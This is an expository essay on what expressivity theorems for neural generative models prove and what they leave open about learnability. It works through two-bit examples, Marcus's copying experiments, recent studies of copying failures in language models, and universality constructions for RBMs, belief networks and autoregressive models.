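# What Expressivity Theorems for Generative Models Say About What Training Will Learn

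## Generative models, and the different things "can learn" may mean

A generative model produces new samples, such as images, text or protein structures, meant to follow the distribution its training data came from. Large language models and image generators are the best-known examples. An expressivity theorem for such a model is a proof that some setting of its adjustable numbers brings it close to a given distribution. For several kinds of generative model, mathematicians have proved that a large enough network can come close to practically any distribution. These theorems prove that suitable settings exist, but not that training will find them, so they don't show on their own that a large enough network can *learn* practically any distribution.

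### Data, networks and losses

A grey-scale image of 28 by 28 pixels is a list of 784 numbers. *Statistical Inference via Generative Models* (Eguchi, 2026) treats a generative model as an estimator of the unknown probability distribution over such lists that the images came from. This unknown distribution is the target distribution, and the modeller sees only a finite sample from it. The sample defines the empirical distribution, which puts equal probability on each training example and none anywhere else.

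A neural network is a formula with many adjustable numbers, called parameters or weights. Each setting of the parameters gives one distribution over outputs, and the set of all distributions an architecture can produce this way is its model class. Expressivity describes which distributions the model class contains or can approximate, regardless of training.

Training needs a loss, a number that is low when the model fits the data well. The standard choice is the average negative log-probability of the $N$ training examples,

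$$\hat L(\theta) = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i=1}^{N}\log p_\theta(x_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for the parameters. *The Principles of Diffusion Models* (2025) sets out why. The Kullback–Leibler divergence, a common measure of how badly $p_\theta$ fits the target, equals the expected value of this loss minus the entropy of the target, and the entropy does not depend on $\theta$. So lowering the expected loss lowers the divergence by the same amount, and the training set supplies an estimate of the expected loss. Gradient descent does the lowering: it computes how the loss would change with each parameter, moves all of them a small step downhill, and repeats. In practice each step uses a small random batch of examples, hence "stochastic" gradient descent.

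The main families of generative models differ in where randomness enters. *If generative AI is the answer, what is the question?* (Tewari, 2025) compares them on this point at length.

- Autoregressive models, which include virtually all large language models, cut an object into a sequence and compute a probability for each possible next element given the earlier ones. To generate, they draw the first element, then the second given the first, and so on to the end.
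- Generative adversarial networks (GANs) draw a vector of random noise and pass it once through a network, the generator; the distribution of the results is the push-forward of the noise. During training a second network, the discriminator, compares generated samples with real ones, and the generator's parameters shift so as to make the two harder to tell apart.
- Variational autoencoders (VAEs) also draw a noise vector, which a decoder network maps to the centre of a simple distribution, usually a Gaussian, and the sample comes from that. Their exact likelihood is too hard to compute, so training raises a lower bound on it with the help of a second network, the encoder.
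- Diffusion models start from pure noise of the same shape as a finished sample and remove the noise in many small steps. At each step the network supplies an estimate of the score, the gradient of the log-density of noised data, which points towards more probable samples.

"Close to the target" also needs a definition, and two are common. The total variation distance between two distributions is the largest gap between the probabilities they give to the same event. It ranges from 0 to 1, and at a distance of 0.01, the probability that a single sample has any given property differs by at most one percentage point. If each distribution is a heap of sand, the Wasserstein distance is the least work needed to reshape one heap into the other, where work is the amount of sand times how far it travels. The two distances can be very different. If one model always outputs 0 and another always outputs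 0.001, their Wasserstein distance is 0.001 and their total variation distance is 1.

### The classical theorem

The oldest universality results concern functions, not distributions. A network with one hidden layer of $N$ units computes

$$G(x)=\sum_{j=1}^{N}\alpha_j\,\sigma(y_j\cdot x+\theta_j),$$

where $\sigma$ is a fixed activation function and the $\alpha_j$, $y_j$ and $\theta_j$ are the weights. Cybenko (1989), in *Approximation by Superpositions of a Sigmoidal Function*, took any continuous $\sigma$ that rises from 0 far to the left to 1 far to the right. The theorem is that for every continuous function $f$ on the unit cube and every error $\varepsilon>0$, there exist a width $N$ and a setting of the weights such that $|G(x)-f(x)|<\varepsilon$ at every point $x$ of the cube. Hornik (1991), in *Approximation Capabilities of Multilayer Feedforward Networks*, extended this to any closed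 and bounded region and any activation that is continuous, bounded and not constant. Later work dropped boundedness too: according to Jiao, Wu and colleagues (2026), in *Error Analysis of Deep Learning*, any continuous activation that is not a polynomial will do.

The width and weights are quantified after $f$ and $\varepsilon$, so they may depend on both, and no single network of fixed size works for every function. Cybenko puts no limit on the number of units or the size of the weights. The guarantee applies only on the region. The statement doesn't involve data, since the proof uses $f$ itself.

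A simple case shows how much that last point matters. *Universal Approximation* (Sutherland, 2025) proves the result for a function $g$ on the interval from 0 to 1 whose slope never exceeds $M$. The proof divides the interval into $\lceil M/\varepsilon\rceil$ pieces of length $\varepsilon/M$ (the last may be shorter). Each piece has a hidden unit that switches on at its left edge and adds the change in $g$ since the previous edge. The output is a staircase that equals $g$ at every edge, and between edges $g$ changes by at most $M\cdot\varepsilon/M=\varepsilon$. With a slope of up to 5 and an error of 0.01, this takes 500 units. The switching points depend only on $M$ and $\varepsilon$, but the step heights require exact values of $g$, so someone with only forty noisy measurements of $g$ could not build this network.

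Cybenko's own proof is even less useful for finding the weights, because it never constructs a network. It assumes that the sums cannot approximate some continuous function arbitrarily well and derives a contradiction. Cybenko wrote that the paper had "focused only on existence" and that most approximation problems would probably need "astronomical numbers of terms". Hornik uses looser language, writing in the abstract that continuous mappings "can be learned uniformly over compact input sets", although the paper's theorem establishes only that they can be approximated.

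### A ladder of claims

How far apart are those two verbs? The statistician Cosma Shalizi, in *Expressive Power vs. Learnability* (2024), a short notebook entry, lists the claims that lie between them. Adapted from functions to distributions, and with one special case left out for the moment, they are:

1. Exact realization: some setting of the parameters gives the target exactly.
2. Approximation: some setting comes as close to the target as one likes. Universal approximation theorems live here.
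3. Unique minimizer: when the loss is an average over the whole target distribution, only the target attains the lowest value.
4. Consistency: as the sample grows, the minimizer of the average loss on the sample converges on the target.
5. Some algorithm produces estimates that converge on the target.
6. A tractable algorithm does.
7. Gradient descent, in the form people actually use, does.

Exact realization implies approximation, but not the other way round, so the first two claims are not in order of increasing strength. Each later claim adds something that the earlier ones left out.

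Strings of two bits are enough for an example. The first bit is a fair coin flip, and the second copies it nine times out of ten. This "noisy copy" is the target distribution, and three others will serve as comparisons.

| | 00 | 01 | 10 | 11 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Noisy copy (target) | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.05 | 0.45 |
| Perfect copy | 0.5 | 0 | 0 | 0.5 |
| Two fair coins | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 | 0.25 |
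| Perfect opposite | 0 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 |

A small autoregressive model for such strings has three parameters. Each passes through the logistic function, which turns any real number into a probability strictly between 0 and 1. The three results are the probabilities that the first bit is 1, that the second is 1 after a 0, and that the second is 1 after a 1.

Setting these to 0.5, 0.1 and 0.9 realizes the noisy copy exactly. The model cannot realize the perfect copy exactly, because it cannot reach a probability of 0 or 1, but it can approximate it. A model whose bits disagree with probability $\delta$ is at total variation distance $\delta$ from the perfect copy, and $\delta$ can be arbitrarily small. The same difference between exact realization and approximation appears in full-size models. Jiao and colleagues review a result for GANs in which a large enough generator comes arbitrarily close,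 in Wasserstein distance, to the empirical distribution of the training set, even if none reproduces it exactly. Approximation can also fail. A model class that treats the two bits as independent coins never gets within 0.41 of the perfect copy in total variation, whatever the coins' biases.

Whether the target is the unique minimizer depends on the loss. With the negative log-probability it is. But suppose the loss checked only how well the model predicts the frequency of 1s in each position taken separately. All four rows of the table have 1s half the time in both positions, so all four tie for the lowest loss, the perfect opposite included. The model class is the same as before and still contains the target. (The special case left out of the list belongs here. For the perfect copy, the log loss has no minimizer in the class, only a lower limit that better and better settings approach,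 and Shalizi gives that situation its own entry, which asks that settings whose loss nears the limit also near the target.)

Consistency concerns estimates made from a sample. In the three-parameter model, minimizing the average log loss on the training strings means matching their observed frequencies. With ten training strings, the probability that none contains a disagreement is $0.9^{10}$, about 35%, and in that case the perfect copy has a lower training loss than the true target. With 10,000 strings, the observed rate of disagreement is usually within 0.6 percentage points of the true 10%. The estimates converge easily because only four strings exist. By contrast, there are $2^{784}$ possible black-and-white images of 28 by 28 pixels, roughly $10^{236}$, which is too many for any dataset to show their frequencies. A model that matched the observed frequencies of such images would only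 reproduce its training examples.

The discussion so far has not addressed computation. As Shalizi points out, writing "argmin" specifies a minimizer without saying how to find it. For two bits, we can simply count how often each string occurs. For strings of 100 bits, the same method is intractable because it fills a table with more than $10^{30}$ entries. Neural networks avoid the table, but finding the weights that minimize their training loss is NP-hard in general, as Sutherland notes, even for a single unit of a common type (the ReLU) with squared loss.

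The log loss of the three-parameter model is bowl-shaped, so gradient descent with small steps reaches the bottom from any start. A slightly different version of the model sets the log-odds that the second bit is 1 to $uv$ after a 1 and $-uv$ after a 0, with $u$ and $v$ as the parameters. The class still contains the noisy copy, which has $uv=\ln 9\approx 2.2$. But the derivative of the loss with respect to $u$ has $v$ as a factor, and the derivative with respect to $v$ has $u$ as a factor. If every parameter starts at zero, the gradient is zero, so gradient descent never moves and the model keeps producing two fair coin flips however much data arrives. A random start avoids this problem, but larger networks have failures that are harder to avoid.

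### Three parts of the error

Statisticians compress much of this into a sum. Bottou and Bousquet, in *The Tradeoffs of Large Scale Learning*, start from the excess error, the amount by which the expected loss of the trained model exceeds the lowest possible. Write $E(f)$ for the expected loss of a model $f$ and $f^*$ for the best of all models. Let $f_{\mathcal F}$ be the best in the class $\mathcal F$, $f_n$ the minimizer of the average loss on $n$ training examples, and $\tilde f_n$ what the algorithm really returns. Then

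$$E(\tilde f_n)-E(f^*)=\underbrace{E(f_{\mathcal F})-E(f^*)}_{\text{approximation}}+\underbrace{E(f_n)-E(f_{\mathcal F})}_{\text{estimation}}+\underbrace{E(\tilde f_n)-E(f_n)}_{\text{optimization}},$$

and averaging over possible training sets gives the three errors.

The two-bit strings show why it is useful to separate these errors. Within the class of independent coins, the best model of the noisy copy is two fair coins, which has an excess loss of 0.53 bits per string, all of it approximation error. The $u,v$ model stuck at its starting point also produces two fair coins and has the same excess loss, but with unlimited data all of it is optimization error. An observer could not tell the two cases apart from the samples, yet a larger model class would fix only the first. Estimation error arises if the two bits happen to match in all ten training strings. As training then pushes the model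 towards the perfect copy, its expected loss on the real target grows without limit.

A universality theorem bounds the approximation error but not the other two errors. Bottou and Bousquet note that a larger family of functions typically has a smaller approximation error but a larger estimation error, so universality may even be a disadvantage. In the extreme case, Sutherland shows that a universal class used for yes-or-no classification can fit every possible labelling of any finite set of points. So no sample size fixed in advance guarantees a good classifier for every data distribution. Large networks can still have a low estimation error, because it depends on more than the number of parameters. Jiao and colleagues review bounds that depend on the size of the weights and can stay useful when parameters outnumber training examples.

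The same split of the error applies to generative models, with additions. A diffusion model also has error from removing noise in finitely many steps. *A Unified Measure-Theoretic View of Diffusion, Score-Based, and Flow Matching Generative Models* (2026) cautions that this numerical error interacts with the error in the learned score, so the total error is not strictly the sum of the parts.

Proofs that control all three errors at once are recent and narrow. The proofs that Jiao and colleagues work through in detail cover regression and certain differential equations. They require a special architecture of many small networks side by side, a prescribed random start, and a version of gradient descent that keeps the weights within set limits. They do not cover ordinary dense or convolutional networks trained in the usual way. The same review's bounds for GANs and diffusion models take the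 optimization error as a given tolerance. *Generative Modeling with Continuous Flows* (2026) analyses stochastic gradient descent for flow matching, a relative of diffusion that learns a velocity field carrying noise to data. However, the approximation error enters as an assumption, and the optimization argument relies on a Polyak–Łojasiewicz condition, which roughly means that the gradient can be small only where the loss is close to its lowest value. The two-bit model violates this condition at $u=v=0$, where the gradient is zero but the loss is 0.53 bits too high.

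## The argument from universal approximation to capability

People sometimes argue from a universality theorem to a prediction about what an AI system will be able to do. Written out in full, the argument has five premises:

1. The competence in question is a function from inputs to outputs, or a distribution over outputs.
2. The model class can approximate that function or distribution.
3. A network of affordable size approximates it well enough.
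4. The training data and the loss favour networks that have the competence over networks that lack it.
5. Training reaches one of the networks that the data and the loss favour.

So the trained system will have the competence.

Universality theorems establish only (2). They assume (1), because they start from a given target, and they leave (3), (4) and (5) open. The five premises together are sufficient for the conclusion, but a system can have the competence even if one of them fails, so a gap in the argument is not evidence that the system will fail. For example, if several solutions fit the data equally well, training may still find the right one, because architectures and training procedures favor some solutions over others (their inductive bias).

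### Who appeals to the theorem

Hornik, Stinchcombe and White (1989), in *Multilayer Feedforward Networks are Universal Approximators*, concluded from their version of the classical theorem that a failed application must result from inadequate learning, too few hidden units, or the lack of a deterministic relation between input and target. This conclusion is sound. The first cause corresponds to a failure of (4) or (5), the second to a failure of (3), and the third to a failure of (1).

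They were less careful about successes, which they called "not just flukes" but a reflection of universal approximation. Polynomials can also approximate any continuous function on a closed interval arbitrarily closely, and Hutter goes through the classical proof in the tutorial slides *Introduction to Neural Network Approximation Theory*. If universality explained networks' success, polynomials should do just as well.

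*A visual proof that neural nets can compute any function*, a chapter of Michael Nielsen's online textbook *Neural Networks and Deep Learning*, argues for (1) by example. Naming a piece of music from a short sample, translating Chinese into English, and describing a film's plot and acting from the video file all amount to computing a function, so "in principle, neural networks can do all these things". Nielsen immediately adds that the existence of such a network does not give us a good way to construct or even recognize it. But he also writes that networks have powerful learning algorithms, and he calls the combination of universality and learning algorithms "an attractive mix". A reader could easily come away believing all five premises, but the proof builds what Nielsen describes as a lookup table and gives no reason to expect the learning algorithms to find that table or anything equivalent.

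People also make this argument in online debates about whether neural networks can extrapolate beyond their training data. One commenter reasoned that extrapolation is a function that takes partial data and returns a continuation, so a large enough network with the right weights can approximate it. The commenter conceded that no algorithm is guaranteed to learn those weights, and that the argument more or less assumes the hard part is already solved. Another participant replied that extrapolating means guessing one particular function, whereas universality holds for all functions at once.

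Recent critics accuse their opponents of missing this gap. Landgrebe and Smith (2026), in *Why machines will still not rule the world*, hold that artificial general intelligence is mathematically impossible. They say that "NN-connectionists" infer that if intelligent behaviour is a function, a large enough network can represent it. They object that the theorem proves only existence, that it covers only fixed functions on closed and bounded domains, and that it presupposes a stable target. These points are all true of the theorem, but the inference they report is only about representation, and they accept that representational capacity is not the bottleneck. In that passage they cite the theorems but nobody who draws the stronger conclusion about capability. Bui (2025), in *Foundations of Artificial Intelligence Frameworks*, complains more vaguely that the theorem "addresses the wrong level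 of abstraction" for questions about general intelligence.

Current teaching texts, such as *From Approximation to Emergence* (2026) and *Pre-Strings Lectures on Artificial Intelligence* (2026), distinguish the existence of a good approximation from whether training will learn it. None of these texts states the whole argument from universal approximation to capability. The argument seems to survive mostly as an impression readers take from the theorem.

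The universal approximation theorem holds for every continuous function, so it gives no reason to expect training to learn one rather than another. A model class that contains the function we want also contains wrong functions that agree with it on every training example. The theorem is tempting to cite because it is rigorous, can be stated informally in one sentence, and applies to a task without any study of that task. Theorems about learning are harder to quote because they come with many conditions.

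### What the theorem can and cannot rebut

The universal approximation theorem can refute the claim that no neural network could do X, even in principle, if X is a continuous function on a closed and bounded region and a small error is acceptable. The claim covers every network in the class, so a single counterexample refutes it, and the theorem guarantees that one exists. This is the *weak use* of universality, and it is valid under those conditions. The *strong use* predicts that a network someone trains will do X, and it needs all five premises.

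The weak use once mattered a great deal. In 1969 Marvin Minsky and Seymour Papert proved that networks without a hidden layer cannot represent many simple functions, such as "exclusive or", which is true when exactly one of two inputs is on. *Multilayer Perceptrons* (Marcus, 2003), a chapter of *The Algebraic Mind*, recounts that early work on connectionism virtually died out as a result. Connectionism is the view that networks of simple units with adjustable connections are the right model of the mind. Two hidden units are enough to represent "exclusive or". One fires when both inputs are on, the other fires when at least one is on, and the output unit subtracts the first signal from the second. The universality theorems removed such obstacles in general, and by 1990 the philosopher Paul Churchland was calling multilayer networks "universal function approximators".

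Levelt (1990) examined whether the proof by Hornik and colleagues implies that networks can represent any symbolic computation. Levelt explained that this question comes first because it makes little sense to spend years putting a domain of knowledge into a network that cannot contain it, and even less to study whether the network could learn it. Hutter likewise calls representation "necessary but not sufficient for learnability", and the weak use establishes that necessary condition.

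Many doubts about neural networks, however, are not doubts "in principle", and the weak use does not answer them. A critic may say that a network of a given size, such as Marcus's example of 50 input units, 30 hidden units and 50 output units, cannot do X. Or the critic may say that networks trained by gradient descent on data of a certain kind will not learn X. Marcus made the second criticism, and called universal approximation "a red herring" in the dispute. Universality favours neither neural networks nor the rival view that the mind manipulates symbols according to rules, because one can also build a symbol-manipulating device to approximate any function that a network can approximate.

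### Which competences are fixed functions?

Premise (1) fits some tasks very well. The possible grey-scale images of 28 by 28 pixels fill a cube in 784 dimensions, and a classifier gives each point in it a label. The only difficulty is that labels change abruptly from one point to the next, which a continuous network cannot reproduce exactly.

Hornik and colleagues have a second version of their theorem for such cases. For any probability distribution over inputs and any error $\varepsilon > 0$, some network stays within $\varepsilon$ of the target function except on a set of inputs whose total probability is below $\varepsilon$. This version also covers unbounded inputs, because any probability distribution puts nearly all its weight on some bounded region. But the guarantee depends on the distribution. If the inputs change after training, rare ones may become common, and the theorem allows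 errors of any size on those.

A sentence has many acceptable translations, so translation defines a function only once somebody picks one for each sentence. Generative models avoid this problem because their target is a distribution over outputs.

A good reply in a conversation depends on everything that came before it, so premise (1) fails if the input is only the latest message. We can restore it by treating the whole history as the input. If histories have a maximum length, there are finitely many of them, and Hornik and colleagues prove that a network with $n$ hidden units can match any function exactly on $n$ points. But a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens (words or pieces of words) allows about $10^{4699}$ different histories of 1,000 tokens, so the network this result guarantees would be far too large to satisfy premise (3), which requires a practical size.

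If inputs have no maximum length, no bounded region contains them all. For a function such as copying a string of any length, the classical theorem therefore guarantees at best a separate network for each maximum length. A single small network may still handle every input. For example, a network that multiplies its one input by 1 copies every number, however large. But we can only know this by looking at the particular function, because the general theorem doesn't cover it.

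In interactive tasks, the system's outputs also affect its later inputs. A negotiator's offers, for example, change what the other side does next. The mapping from histories to replies is still a function, but it affects which histories occur. A network that is accurate on average over negotiations between people may therefore be inaccurate in negotiations where it takes part.

Landgrebe and Smith argue that there is a deeper obstacle, because human behaviour comes from a *non-ergodic* process, one in which the average along a single run can differ from the average over all possible runs. They illustrate this with a gamble that multiplies a player's wealth by 1.5 or 0.6 with equal probability. Average wealth across all players grows by 5% per round, but a typical player's wealth shrinks by about 5%, because one win and one loss together multiply it by 0.9. They conclude from non-ergodicity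 that the data a system meets in use will always come from a different distribution than its training data, so low training error guarantees nothing about how the system will perform in use.

A change of distribution breaks the usual guarantee, which is a problem for premise (4). But a function that produces good replies may still exist, and a trained network may still be able to approximate it. For example, Landgrebe and Smith's gamble is non-ergodic, yet two multipliers and a coin flip describe it completely, and a tiny network can represent the distribution of its next step. They say that this simple case does not generalize to real complex systems. They may be right, but then something other than non-ergodicity must explain why those systems are hard to model.

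### Does the network answer 1111 or 1110?

The best-known example of the gap between representing and learning comes from "Relations between Variables," the next chapter of Marcus's book. A learner sees four inputs, 1010, 0100, 1110 and 0000, each paired with an identical output. When asked for the output for 1111, nearly everyone answers 1111 because they conclude that the rule is to copy the input. But the last digit was 0 in every example, so "copy the first three digits, then write 0" fits equally well. The first and third digits also agree in every example, so a rule that swaps them fits too.

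| Input | Copy | Copy three digits, then write 0 | Swap first and third digits |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1010 (training) | 1010 | 1010 | 1010 |
| 0100 (training) | 0100 | 0100 | 0100 |
| 1110 (training) | 1110 | 1110 | 1110 |
| 0000 (training) | 0000 | 0000 | 0000 |
| 1111 (new) | 1111 | 1110 | 1111 |
| 1000 (new) | 1000 | 1000 | 0010 |

These three candidates are among the $16^{12}$, or about 281 trillion, functions that fit the examples, which fix the output for only four of the 16 four-bit strings. A large enough network can represent any of them.

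Marcus trained a small network with one input unit and one output unit per digit, and a few hidden units between them, on strings that end in 0. Given 1111, it generally returned 1110. The reason lies in the way gradient descent changes the weights. In the simplest case, with no hidden layer, the weight $w_{ji}$ from input $x_i$ to output $y_j$ changes at each step by

$$\Delta w_{ji}=\eta\,(t_j-y_j)\,x_i,$$

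where $t_j$ is the correct output and $\eta$ is a small constant. In training, the fourth input is always 0, so the weights leading out of it never change. If they start at zero they stay there, and the network gives 1111 the same output as 1110, which it has learned to copy. If they start at random values they keep those values, and so contain no information about copying. The fourth output unit, meanwhile, learns from its own errors alone, and its correct value was always 0. Success on the other three digits teaches it nothing.

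Marcus stressed that the algorithm makes no mistake here. In the training data the last digit is never 1, and the network extends that regularity in a mathematically legitimate way. "Copy" and "copy three digits, then write 0" both have zero training error, so a better optimizer would not help. This limits a remark in Hutter's slides that the capacity to approximate equals the capacity to learn when an algorithm finds the global minimum. The remark holds if the loss covers every input, but if the loss covers only four strings, trillions of functions reach the global minimum.

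A different encoding resolves the ambiguity. Read as binary numbers, the training strings are 10, 4, 14 and 0. Suppose a network takes this number through a single input unit and has a single weight $w$ and output $wx$. Only $w=1$ fits the examples, so the network maps 15 to 15, which is 1111 in binary. This less expressive model class gives the answer people give because it excludes the other functions that fit the examples. Marcus points out that networks of this kind always generalize copying to all numbers but cannot learn an arbitrary mapping such as a telephone directory.

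Marcus tested whether the problem was just that the fourth input unit never switched on. He trained a network on two tasks, with an extra input to select between them. The network learned to invert all 16 strings, turning each 0 into a 1 and each 1 into a 0, so the fourth input was often on. Its copying examples all ended in 0, and it still failed to copy 1111. Marcus also trained a network to predict the next word in sentences such as "a rose is a rose" and "a lily is a lily". Given "a blicket is a", it did not predict "blicket", even when its training included the word in other sentences. People extend such patterns easily. Marcus (1998) notes that anyone who learns that "blicket" is a verb can produce "blicketing".

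### The connectionist reply

Connectionists disputed the psychology and the choice of test more than the simulations. Marcus and colleagues had played seven-month-old infants two minutes of made-up sentences that shared one pattern, such as "ga na ga" (ABA). The infants then paid more attention to sentences of entirely new syllables when those sentences broke the pattern. Marcus took this as evidence that infants learn abstract rules. McClelland and Plaut answered that the findings do not "really cut any ice" on that question, and described several ways infants might succeed by picking up statistical information. Other researchers reported that, under certain settings, networks could tell such patterns apart at better than chance even when repetition was the only clue.

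Jeffrey Elman, who had designed the word-prediction network, replied with a simulation in which the network did generalize. According to *Relations between Variables*, that simulation missed the point because it used a function that was not one-to-one and stayed within the range of the training data. The dispute was also about what "generalize" means. In the ordinary sense, a network generalizes whenever it gets a new input right, which networks do all the time. Marcus used the word more strictly, to mean success on inputs with a feature value that never appeared in training.

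Marcus had granted from the start that networks can represent copying, so neither side's case depended on what networks can represent. The open questions were which solution the data and the learning rule select (premises 4 and 5), and whether people reach 1111 through a built-in capacity for rules or through long experience of things that repeat.

### Copying in present language models

Large language models are transformers, which use a mechanism called attention to let each position in a text draw information from earlier positions. Transformers readily learn to copy by matching the last few tokens of the copy to the same tokens in the original and outputting the token that comes next there. This works for any token, so the digit-by-digit learning in Marcus's network is not their main weakness.

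Frontier language models can fail to copy repetitive text. *Copying Under Repetition* (Guo, Yang and colleagues, 2026) tested GPT-5.5, Gemini 3.1 Pro, DeepSeek V4 Pro and Qwen3.5, which newer models have since overtaken, on strings of 30 to 3,000 letters. The models copied random letters almost flawlessly, but on long runs of one repeated letter they often wrote far too many or stopped early. *Frontier Language Models Struggle to Copy* (Wen, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) found the same weakness with strings made from two symbols. Each string repeated a block of 4 to 10 symbols up to a length of 1,000, with some symbols then flipped at random. The models copied less accurately when fewer symbols were flipped, which left more exact repetition. Ordinary text can also cause trouble. In *When Copying Is Hard* (2026), the best of three frontier models reproduced 99% of random sequences exactly but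 only 56% of passages from contracts.

Copying comes close to meeting the first three premises. Up to a maximum length, it is a fixed function on a finite set. Wen and colleagues prove that a two-layer transformer can copy every binary string up to a maximum length that grows with the permitted size of the weights. Their proof covers RoPE, the most common method of encoding token order. Frontier models are much larger than this transformer, so Wen and colleagues look for the cause of the copying failures in training and inductive bias.

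Their explanation has the same structure as Marcus's example. A model can copy by position, finding the $k$-th symbol of the original to write the $k$-th symbol of the copy, or it can copy by matching context. On random strings the two methods nearly always agree, because a stretch of ten or twenty symbols rarely occurs twice. On repetitive strings, only copying by position is reliable. Wen and colleagues trained small transformers on random two-symbol strings of up to 100 symbols. The models copied these strings perfectly but did badly on strings in which one symbol was much more common than the other. Models trained on the unbalanced strings instead copied every kind of string tested almost perfectly, but still not longer ones.

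Changing the architecture also helped. Guo and colleagues trained six-layer transformers, using five standard ways of handling order, to copy strings of up to 2,000 letters, many of them repetitive. Near that maximum length, none of the five averaged more than 26% accuracy on strings of a single repeated letter. A two-layer network with half the width and a different position encoding, trained for somewhat more steps, copied every test string of up to 2,000 letters without error in all three training runs.

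## How the proofs that a model class can represent any distribution work

Sutherland's staircase network stores values of the target function, one step per hidden unit. Universality proofs for generative models construct networks that store probabilities or samples in much the same way. The proofs for Boltzmann machines, belief networks, autoregressive models and push-forward networks differ mainly in where the network stores these values, though they look very different.

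### One hidden unit for each string

A restricted Boltzmann machine (RBM) is a generative model of strings of $n$ bits. It has $n$ visible units, which hold the string, and $m$ hidden units. Every unit is either on (1) or off (0). Weights connect each visible unit to each hidden unit, with no connections inside either group. Montúfar (2018), in *Restricted Boltzmann Machines*, derives a convenient formula for the probability of a visible string $v$:

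$$p(v)=\frac{1}{Z}\,e^{b\cdot v}\prod_{j=1}^{m}\left(1+e^{w_j\cdot v+c_j}\right).$$

Here $b$ is the list of visible biases, $w_j$ and $c_j$ are the weights and bias of hidden unit $j$, and $Z$ makes the probabilities sum to 1. Each hidden unit contributes one factor, in which the 1 comes from its off state and the exponential from its on state. The *mass* of a string is its probability before division by $Z$. Adding a hidden unit multiplies each string's mass by a number greater than 1.

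Le Roux and Bengio (2008), in *Representational Power of Restricted Boltzmann Machines and Deep Belief Networks*, used this to adjust one string at a time. For a chosen string $s$, they give a new hidden unit the weights and bias

$$w=a\left(s-\tfrac12\right),\qquad c=\lambda-w\cdot s,$$

where the ½ comes off every bit. A little algebra gives $w\cdot v+c=\lambda-\tfrac{a}{2}d$, with $d$ the number of bits in which $v$ differs from $s$. The string $s$ itself has $d=0$, so its mass grows by a factor of $1+e^{\lambda}$. Every other string has $d\ge 1$, so its factor is at most $1+e^{\lambda-a/2}$, which approaches 1 as $a$ grows. The hidden unit has become a detector for one string, and $\lambda$ sets how much that string gains.

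The noisy copy, which gives 00 and 11 a probability of 0.45 each and 01 and 10 a probability of 0.05 each, needs two such detectors. With all weights at zero, the four strings have equal mass, which we can set to 1. A detector for 00 with $\lambda=\ln 8$ multiplies its mass by 9, and another does the same for 11. The masses are now 9, 1, 1 and 9, and dividing them by their total of 20 gives the target probabilities. With $a=20$, each detector also multiplies the masses of its string's neighbours by about 1.0004, but increasing $a$ makes this spillover arbitrarily small.

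The full proof must also handle strings with probability zero. An RBM can't match these exactly, because every factor in the formula is positive, so the proof gives the strings with positive probability far more mass. It adds a detector for each of them, from least to most probable. The first detector raises its string's mass until it is far larger than the mass of any other string, and each later detector raises its own string's mass until the ratio to the previous string's mass is right. The order matters because a hidden unit can raise a string's mass relative to the others but can't lower it. Each new detector leaves all other masses practically unchanged, so it preserves the earlier ratios. As the first $\lambda$ grows, the Kullback–Leibler divergence from the target goes to zero.

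*Refinements of Universal Approximation Results for Deep Belief Networks* (Montufar and Ay, 2010) shows that about half as many hidden units are enough when the strings can be paired so that each pair differs in only one bit. A detector can ignore that bit when it checks for a match, and the weight on that bit then sets the two strings' gains separately. The visible biases can handle one pair without any hidden unit. For the noisy copy, the biases put nearly all the probability on 00 and 01 in the ratio nine to one, and a single hidden unit raises the probabilities of 10 and 11 in the ratio one to nine. The method does not work for three strings, because a detector that ignores two bits responds to four strings but has only three free parameters, so the fourth gain depends on the other three.

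### Moving probability from layer to layer

A deep belief network stacks many layers of on-off units. The top two layers form an RBM. In each layer below them, the units switch on independently of one another, each with a probability that depends on a weighted sum of the units in the layer above. The bottom layer is the generated string.

In 2008 Ilya Sutskever and Geoffrey Hinton proved that such a network can approximate any distribution over bit strings even if every layer is narrow, provided there are enough layers. Montufar and Ay explain the basic step, *sharing*, which takes some probability from one string and gives it to another while leaving the rest nearly unchanged. In its simplest form the construction goes through all the strings in an order where each differs from the next in a single bit, such as 00, 01, 11, 10. The top of the network produces the first string every time.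 Each layer after that leaves the current string alone with some probability and otherwise passes on the next one:

| | 00 | 01 | 11 | 10 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Top of the network | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |
| After one sharing step | 0.45 | 0.55 | 0 | 0 |
| After two | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.50 | 0 |
| After three | 0.45 | 0.05 | 0.45 | 0.05 |

The last row is the noisy copy. In general, if the strings in order are $s_1,s_2,\dots$, the layer that handles $s_k$ keeps it with probability

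$$\frac{p(s_k)}{p(s_k)+p(s_{k+1})+\cdots}$$

and otherwise turns it into $s_{k+1}$. All other strings pass through unchanged.

The single-bit order is necessary because the units in a layer are sampled independently. If a layer had to turn 00 into 11 half the time, two independent units would also produce 01 and 10. When only one bit changes, one unit is random and the rest copy the layer above.

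That unit must behave randomly after only one string, and a single weighted sum is enough for this. In the first sharing step, the unit for the second bit can use the sum $0.2-20h_1+40h_2$, where $h_1$ and $h_2$ are the bits above it. After 00 the sum is 0.2, which the logistic function turns into a probability of 0.55. In the other three cases the unit copies its bit: after 10 the sum is about −20, so the unit stays off, and after 01 or 11 it is at least 20, so the unit switches on.

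Since a sharing step changes the weights of only one unit, later proofs run several sequences of steps side by side in the same layers, so the belief network needs fewer layers. It still stores the same list of probabilities, spread over its layers rather than over hidden units as in the RBM.

### A row for every prefix

For autoregressive models, a rule of elementary probability does most of the work. The chain rule splits the probability of any string $w_1\dots w_T$ into next-symbol probabilities:

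$$p(w_1\dots w_T)=p(\text{end}\mid w_1\dots w_T)\prod_{t=1}^{T}p(w_t\mid w_1\dots w_{t-1}).$$

*Structured Voronoi Sampling* (2023) gives the formula in this form, with a special symbol that ends the string. The formula is an identity, and *An Introduction to Neural Data Compression* (2022) notes that it requires no assumptions about the data. A model can therefore represent a distribution over whole strings if it gives the right distribution over the next symbol after each prefix.

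A distribution over the next symbol is much easier to represent. The lecture note *Machine Learning* (2025) observes that if there are $C$ possible symbols, a softmax with $C$ parameters is enough. (A softmax turns any $C$ numbers into $C$ positive probabilities that add up to 1.) The network then only has to map each prefix to a list of $C$ numbers. If strings have a maximum length, there are finitely many prefixes, so such a network exists by Hornik and colleagues' result that a network can match any function exactly on finitely many points.

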